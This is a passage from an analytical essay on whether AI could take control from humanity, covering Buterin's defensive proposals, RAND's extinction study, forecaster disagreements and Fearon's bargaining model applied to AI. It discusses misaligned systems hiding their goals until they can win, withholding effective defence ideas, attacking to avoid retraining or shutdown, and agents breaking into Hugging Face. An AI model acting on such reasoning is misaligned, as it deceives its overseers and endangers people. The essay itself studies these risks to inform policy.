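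The guide also says that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not while they develop it. The Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample, since OpenAI was still testing the agents. It shows that developers need engineering controls before deployment. The break-in does not defeat the argument for such controls, because OpenAI's were faulty and better ones might have worked.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they do not know what comes after it. Yudkowsky and Soares write mostly about that later period, so some of the disagreement is about which period matters and how soon it will arrive.

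Patel agrees that power comes mainly from authority and trust, but expects AI to acquire them through business. An automated firm would start with contracts, customers and legal protection, which a lone schemer would have to steal or fake. Patel gives no growth rates, but suppose, as an illustration, that such firms begin with 1% of the economy and grow by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 2%. They would make up half the economy in about 19 years, without anyone having planned it.

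Who would have lost in that case depends on whether shareholders could still understand the firms and replace whoever ran them. If they could, they would simply be rich. If they could do neither, humans would control the firms only formally. Automated firms would also be formidable opponents for a lone rogue system, because they would have money, computers and capable AI of their own. A takeover by a single system is therefore less likely in Patel's scenario.

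### If people have AI too

People facing an AI system would have more than their present abilities. Grace argues that AI systems should be compared with people who have the latest tools. She wrote in 2022 that an AI artist would be enormously faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than a human artist using the image generators that had just appeared.

She does see some advantages in a system that acts for itself. Every step it takes can serve its final goal, and it doesn't have to stop and consult a separate tool. Not having to stop matters most for quick, small tasks. Someone who can multiply large numbers mentally will do it more often than someone who has to find a calculator, but won't make a much better decision about a mortgage, because finding the calculator takes a tiny part of the time. On this reasoning, people with tools could keep up in slow, important work such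 as science, but would fall behind in situations that change by the second, such as a fast-moving conflict.

The fullest argument that people could defend themselves against AI is Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025). It responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of the scenario's endings, an American company and its Chinese rival build misaligned AI systems, which merge into one called Consensus-1. It gains the trust of both governments, covers much of the land with factories and solar panels, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives one side almost godlike technology while everyone else's defences stay much as they are today, even though medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

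Buterin suggests that better ventilation and air treatment could cut the transmission of airborne disease fourfold, rapid testing threefold and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together that is 4 × 3 × 1.5, or an 18-fold reduction. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would stop spreading. But because the factors multiply, moderate shortfalls in each would make the total reduction much smaller. If the three measures achieved only 2, 1.5 and 1.2, the reduction would be 3.6-fold, and measles would still spread. An enemy could also design an attack to get around these defences.

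Buterin thinks attackers have the advantage in computer security only while they have better tools for finding flaws. Once software developers have equally good tools, they can find the flaws before releasing their software. He adds that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, we should reconsider how powerful superintelligence is.

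To counter superhuman persuasion, he proposes giving each person an AI assistant loyal to them, so that the persuader faces the person and a slightly weaker AI together. Equipping everyone would take a long time, but he thinks protecting politicians, officials and a few people in companies might be enough in a short crisis.

Buterin does not claim that people would win easily, but a defence that made an attack likely to fail at least partly could still deter an AI system with a lot to lose. Suppose the system expects to get 70% of what it wants by living alongside people, all of it if an attack succeeds, and none of it if an attack fails. It should then attack only if its chance of success is above 70%. But if it expects people to retrain it or switch it off, it has little to lose, and even an attack with poor odds may be worth trying.

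### Who builds the defences

Buterin lists three conditions for these defences to work. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must not be able to disable all their defences at once by hacking, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare. His critics mostly argue that these conditions would already have failed.

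Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a friendly AI of similar strength could block any particular attack. But in the AI 2027 scenario, nobody knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the personal assistants Buterin wants would not be loyal either. Abram Demski, in the same discussion, adds that the defences would come from AI systems, and that the best systems would all be on the other side. Those systems could decline to invent any defence that threatened them, or invent a poor version. Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI is bound to keep pace, nobody had already built one that could talk people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots.

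Even where defences existed, protecting one country's networks would not stop a much larger army of robots built elsewhere.

Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeover, thought people might catch a system that held back. They could ask it for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own list, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. They could then train the system not to leave such ideas out. Kokotajlo compared such a system to OpenAI, which could do much more to prevent any company from gaining too much power over the world. Many people would like it to, but they don't agree on what it should do, so he argued that its inaction proves nothing. He thought a misaligned system could likewise fund plenty of defensive projects except the ones that would work. Lukas Finnveden answered that united employees could put far more pressure on their own AI than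 a few outside groups can put on a company. Kokotajlo conceded this, but he had imagined a company whose leaders trusted the system.

They also disagreed about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo fears that friendly systems six months behind would lose, and expects that making a system safe would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month lead would matter little if it took years to build the factories and weapons for a takeover.

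Buterin explains in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, why the answer depends on the kind of growth. If two AI systems grow at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio between them stays constant. If growth itself speeds up as a system improves, a small lead widens. Suppose each system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability x, so that dx/dt = x², and the leader starts 10% ahead:

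| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The follower seems to keep up for most of this period, then suddenly falls behind. The equation leaves out everything that slows growth in practice, such as chip shortages. It also leaves out what the follower learns from the leader, although rival companies hire each other's staff and copy each other's products. But it shows why people who expect AI to speed up its own development put little faith in a balance of power.

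Several misaligned systems might also fight each other. One reader suggested that a system expecting a third of the spoils from an alliance of three might prefer to help humanity in return for 80%. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could not make the system keep its promise once it no longer needed them, and could not trust any tool it gave them to check that it would. This is the commitment problem that Schelling described, and it seems to be a decisive reason not to rely on such a bargain. The AI systems would face the same problem with each other, unless they could verify one another's intentions in ways that people cannot.

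### Killing everyone and taking control

In 2025 a RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician examined whether AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread.

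They considered three routes:

| Route | Main obstacle | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Even the world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or ruin all farmland | Catastrophic, but probably not extinction |
| Engineered disease | Some communities would isolate themselves | Possible |
| Heating the climate | Ordinary carbon emissions would leave habitable places, and producing far stronger gases would mean evading international monitoring | Possible with the stronger gases |

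Vermeer concludes that human extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

The team found that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep going after human society collapsed. The last three all become easier with greater capability, so a system that met one of them would be more likely to meet the others. This makes meeting all four more likely than it would be if the requirements were independent. Vermeer says that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

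*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, objects that a superintelligence would not have to choose from RAND's three routes and that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. When German bombers destroyed central Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, or about one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI system that had gained control in this way could decide later what to do with the survivors.

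The group is surely right that control requires far less killing than extinction, and RAND's study does not address control. But Rotterdam is an example that favours the group's argument. The Dutch surrendered with a German army already in their country, and Britain did not surrender after far heavier bombing that year. An AI system would need a comparable way to enforce its orders, so it again matters who controls the robots and weapons.

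### What the forecasters disagree about

Vermeer reports that forecasters often put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0% and 10%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. The two groups remained far apart even though participants had months to exchange arguments.

The institute tried to find out why in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The question was about an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers:

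| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics expected powerful AI as confidently as the others, but doubted that it would destroy humanity this century. They expected people to have far more time to respond, and thought that killing or permanently crippling a whole species would be very hard. Most of the gap between the two groups disappeared when the forecasts covered a thousand years.

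The groups also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. Most of their disagreement was therefore about things that no test in the next few years was likely to settle.

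It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a year or two, and AI specialists may have chosen their field because they were already worried. Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Their error is a reason to expect capable AI sooner than they thought, but it doesn't show what such AI would do to people.

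Small differences in assumptions can greatly change the estimated chance that AI destroys humanity. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If AI did become that powerful, its goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is about 66%.

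Only the last of Cappelen's four routes involves people defeating a hostile and extremely powerful AI, and even there they succeed by catching it in time to switch it off.

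## What the case for caution needs

How much danger AI poses depends only partly on who would win a conflict. The chance of human defeat also depends on whether people build dangerous systems, whether any of those systems are misaligned and whether conflict follows.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people build such systems, a 25% chance that one is then misaligned, and a 50% chance that it then comes into conflict with people. The chance of a conflict is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 10%. The chance that people are defeated is then 2% if AI would win one conflict in five, and 9% if it would win nine in ten.

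Settling who would win could therefore change the estimated risk by a factor of 4.5, but the other questions can matter as much. Someone who is certain that AI would win a conflict but puts the chance of one at 1% should be less worried than someone who thinks people would usually win but puts the chance at 10%.

### How much risk is too much?

The example of a one-year delay in AI development shows how large a risk would justify a precaution with major drawbacks. For simplicity, the example includes only people now alive and assumes that defeat would kill everyone.

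About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay costs six million lives. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of risk removed saves 80 million lives on average, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of defeat by 0.075 points. The benefits of AI could be much larger. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The second row of the table assumes that it would prevent half of all deaths:

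| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Break-even cut in the chance of defeat | As a share of a 2% risk | As a share of a 9% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 0.075 points | 4% | 1% |
| 30 million | 0.375 points | 19% | 4% |

A delay that removed a fifth of the risk would be worthwhile in all four cases. Who would win mostly affects how much of the risk a delay has to remove. But if the chance of an existential catastrophe is only 0.12%, as the sceptical forecasters estimate, a year's delay would have to remove over 60% of the risk to break even in the first row, and even removing all of it would not be enough in the second. The case for delay is weaker than these figures suggest if a takeover would leave most people alive, but counting future generations would strengthen it, probably by a much larger amount.

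There is good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, because a takeover might be impossible to undo, whereas people can end an unnecessary delay. This doesn't justify every precaution, since some precautions are hard to undo too. A world authority with the power to inspect every large computer might keep that power long after the danger had passed. Deaths during a delay are also permanent. Expected-value calculations become unreliable when the probabilities are tiny, because anyone can invent a one-in-a-billion disaster that a favoured policy would prevent.

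### Why two sides might not fight

Even a misaligned AI system might prefer a deal to a fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) starts from a puzzle. War destroys things both sides value, so both would gain by agreeing on a split beforehand, yet wars still happen. In his example, two parties must divide $100. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives the winner the whole $100. If each has a 50% chance of winning, war is worth (0.5 × 100) − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

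Applying the same costs to people and an AI system shows how the chance of winning changes the terms:

| AI's chance of winning | War is worth this to the AI | War is worth this to people | AI's share in a deal both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | $60 | $0 to $40 |
| 50% | $30 | $30 | $30 to $70 |
| 90% | $70 | −$10 | $70 to $100 |

A deal is possible in every row, but an AI system that would probably win a war can demand most of what it wants without fighting. Who would win therefore matters even if no war happens.

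Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties still fight. One is that they disagree about the odds and can't settle the disagreement by talking. If both sides think they have a 75% chance of winning, each demands at least $55, and no split will satisfy them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better information about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work. An AI system that had found a flaw in a power grid's software would have the same problem, because people would fix the flaw as soon as the system proved it existed.

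The other reason is that neither side can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. In many repeated games, players keep their deals because the other side could retaliate in the next round, but a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. Conflict is therefore more likely, as well as more serious, when defeat is permanent.

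An advantage to attacking first can remove every stable deal. Suppose the AI system wins 80% of the time if it attacks first and 30% of the time if people attack first. With the same $20 costs, the AI system needs at least $60 to hold back and people need at least $50, which together exceed the $100 at stake. Fearon doubts that this often starts wars by itself, and notes that European leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. He thinks it mainly makes other disputes harder to settle.

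None of this gives a probability of war, so the 50% chance of conflict in the worked example is still a guess. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later article on Fearon's theory, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether any particular war starts is partly random.

### Could people make a deal with AI systems?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity. He argues that the usual obstacles to a deal would be especially severe.

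The two sides would probably disagree about the odds, because nobody has fought such a war before and scores on AI tests do not show how likely each side is to win. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, since many assume that AI systems will never be more than docile tools.

AI systems also keep improving, which makes their promises harder to trust. Suppose people and an AI system divide $100 now and another $100 later, and a war now would settle both. The system has a 20% chance of winning now and will have a 90% chance later, when it can demand at least $70 of the second $100. Even if it offers people the whole $100 now, they can expect at most $130 in total. Fighting now is worth $140 to them (80% of $200, minus the $20 cost of fighting), so they attack. If the system's chance of winning were going to rise only to 40%, people could get as much as $180 peacefully and would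 have no reason to attack. Powell (2006) also finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. Goldstein thinks AI systems could cause such shifts by suddenly gaining new abilities or by improving themselves. A system that expected people to attack for this reason might attack first.

Some of the most important deals would change the balance of power between people and AI systems. An AI system becomes weaker in every later dispute if it agrees to have an off-switch, and people become weaker if they agree to let it improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited amount shifts some power to the AI system.

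He also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human armies often respect limits that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, partly because each side has its own cities to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and the data centres they run on may be inside human cities.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping how fast they grow, trading with AI systems, and giving them legal rights or even a territory such as Antarctica. Better measurement and a cap would be useful whether or not a system could be trusted. Rights and territory are riskier because they would give AI systems resources that people now hold, which would leave people in a weaker position if conflict broke out anyway.

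The bargaining model also stops being reassuring when one side is overwhelmingly stronger. Goldstein leaves out AI systems that strong, and compares them to humans stepping on anthills. In Fearon's example, a party that was certain to win at no cost would value war at the full $100 at stake, so no offer could be better than fighting. A reader of Goldstein's online introduction, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, had always pictured an AI disaster as like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. Unlike either, a superintelligence could understand an offer, but it might have no reason to accept one. Bargaining is therefore most promising with systems that people have a decent chance of beating.

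### Patient and impatient systems

A system must also have a reason to fight. Grace points out that taking over the universe is a terrible way to pursue most goals. Doing so might help her find romance if it took no effort, but it is so difficult that the idea is laughable. She imagines AI systems that try to increase Amazon's market share without ever finding that murdering everyone is the best way. Systems with short-term goals have even less reason to try. For example, someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess should not spend the time acquiring resources.

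Grace accepts that a takeover would probably be easier for an AI system than for her, and asks how much easier. The more likely a system is to win, the more goals would make an attempt worthwhile. The chance of conflict in the worked example therefore depends partly on the system's chance of winning, and someone who raises one estimate should usually raise the other.

An impatient system might attack too early, fail and alert people to the danger, whereas a patient one would wait until it expected to win. How long a system should wait depends on whether it expects to survive. Suppose it has a 5% chance of winning now and would have a 60% chance in three years. Waiting is better if its chance of surviving until then, with its goals unchanged, is more than one in twelve (5/60). If its developers replace each model within a year, it might do better to attack at once, unless it expects its successors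 to share its goals.

Patient AI systems would start fewer conflicts but win a larger share of them, which could raise people's overall chance of defeat. If impatient systems had a 10% chance of starting a conflict and won one in five, people's chance of defeat would be 2%. If patient systems had a 4% chance of starting one but won nine in ten, it would be 3.6%. Contests that researchers arrange between AI systems and people are a poor guide to this risk, because a patient attacker chooses which contests take place.

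Patient systems also make a quiet period less reassuring. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's systems are misaligned, and that half of all misaligned systems would have revealed it by now. If no sign of misalignment has appeared, the chance falls only to about 11% (10/90), because the patient half would have behaved just like safe systems so far.

There has not been a quiet period. Amodei treats the Hugging Face break-in as a warning, and worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He says the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Nearly any early warning will be easy to dismiss for the same reason, since it comes before an attack that does enormous damage.

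### The corporation objection

Grace thinks the argument for AI catastrophe may prove too much, because most of it still works when she replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals and can do far more than any individual. Their goals differ from most people's, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, we should expect them to take control of the future from humanity. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the world.

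She considers the replies that the people in a corporation can restrain it and that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to take over. She answers that anyone who relies on these differences between corporations and AI has to include them in the argument. That is fair, and including them improves the argument. A corporation's employees can refuse orders, leak documents or quit, and they need clean air and food like everyone else. A company made up entirely of AI systems might lack all of these restraints. It could also think faster than any board of directors and copy its best workers.

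Corporations do not always stay under control, as the East India Company showed in India. But even that company depended on a charter from Parliament, which eventually took over its territories. Today's corporations face rivals, and states with far more force than they have. The comparison is a good reason to think that people could live with many moderately capable AI systems, as long as governments and competitors stayed strong enough to restrain them. We can infer much less from it about one system, or a group of cooperating systems, far ahead of everyone else.

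Grace concludes that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see why anyone would think such a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

### Losing control by delegating

People could also lose control without any conflict. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand over most of the decisions that matter. The systems may also take over other decisions, because they are good at manipulating situations. Once they make most decisions, people no longer control the future, and it turns out badly by human standards. Being cheaper or faster than people might be enough for this to happen, even if the systems weren't wiser.

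The main counterargument is that people don't usually lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at its task. A route planner makes thousands of small decisions, but the driver chooses the destination and will notice if the car arrives somewhere else. The comparison works less well when the owner can't judge the result. Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child could not tell which of the many applicants were honest and which were only good at interviews. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a broader worry in 2014, that direct human control becomes harder when machines do nearly all the productive work, including management and investment.

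The last step, from losing control to a bad future, is the most doubtful. Systems with roughly the same goals as people might run things well. Grace thinks training could bring systems' values fairly close to human ones, much as image generators learned to draw faces without leaving out the nose. One of her readers replied that a system's grasp of human values is much harder to check than a drawing of a face, where anyone can spot a missing nose.

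Delegation does not depend on the overriding claim, because people would hand over control themselves. If they later wanted it back, the AI systems would already have many of the resources and might not need to be much more intelligent than people to keep those resources.

### Which policies depend on who would win

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop the development of more capable AI everywhere until people learn how to build it safely, however long that takes. A much higher chance of defeat is needed to justify a long halt than a short delay. In the earlier example, if AI would prevent six million deaths a year, a 30-year halt would lose 180 million lives and would have to cut the risk by 2.25 percentage points to save as many. That is impossible if the risk is 2% but quite possible if it is 9%. If AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, the halt would have to cut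 the risk by more than 11 points, which is impossible even if the risk is 9%.

Their policy therefore relies heavily on the overriding claim, unless future generations are given great weight. They would reject a 10% chance of conflict as far too low. If conflict and defeat are both nearly certain, even a very long halt is easy to justify.

Amodei wants to slow AI development rather than stop it. In September 2026 he proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he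 believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes laws instead, including limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. He also objects to treating the danger as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because its size depends on how carefully people build AI. That objection is a useful correction to the worked example, where every percentage depends partly on what people do.

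The case for a slower pace requires only that AI systems could do great harm and that developers would use the extra time well. It doesn't depend on the overriding claim. A network of hijacked computers could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, by Amodei's estimate, without ruling anyone. But his conditions for a slowdown may not be compatible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports keeping advanced chips from China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Chip restrictions may gain time for American companies, but they also make the global agreement harder to reach.

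Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning strengthening society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from many kinds of harm. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies or governments, partly because one failure could then affect everyone. Their policy is good if people can keep limiting what AI systems can do. If the overriding claim is true of the systems people build, resilience could still help against accidents and weaker systems, but it would not be enough to keep people in control.

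According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". His argument assumes that superior AI would let one country dominate others, which is close to the overriding claim, and that the winning country would control its AI. If the overriding claim were true and the system were misaligned, the country that finished first would lose along with everyone else. Opponents of a slowdown therefore need good reason to think that misalignment is unlikely, that people could defeat a misaligned system, or that a slowdown would not help.

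Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, doubts that research will slow but thinks companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would limit misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible.
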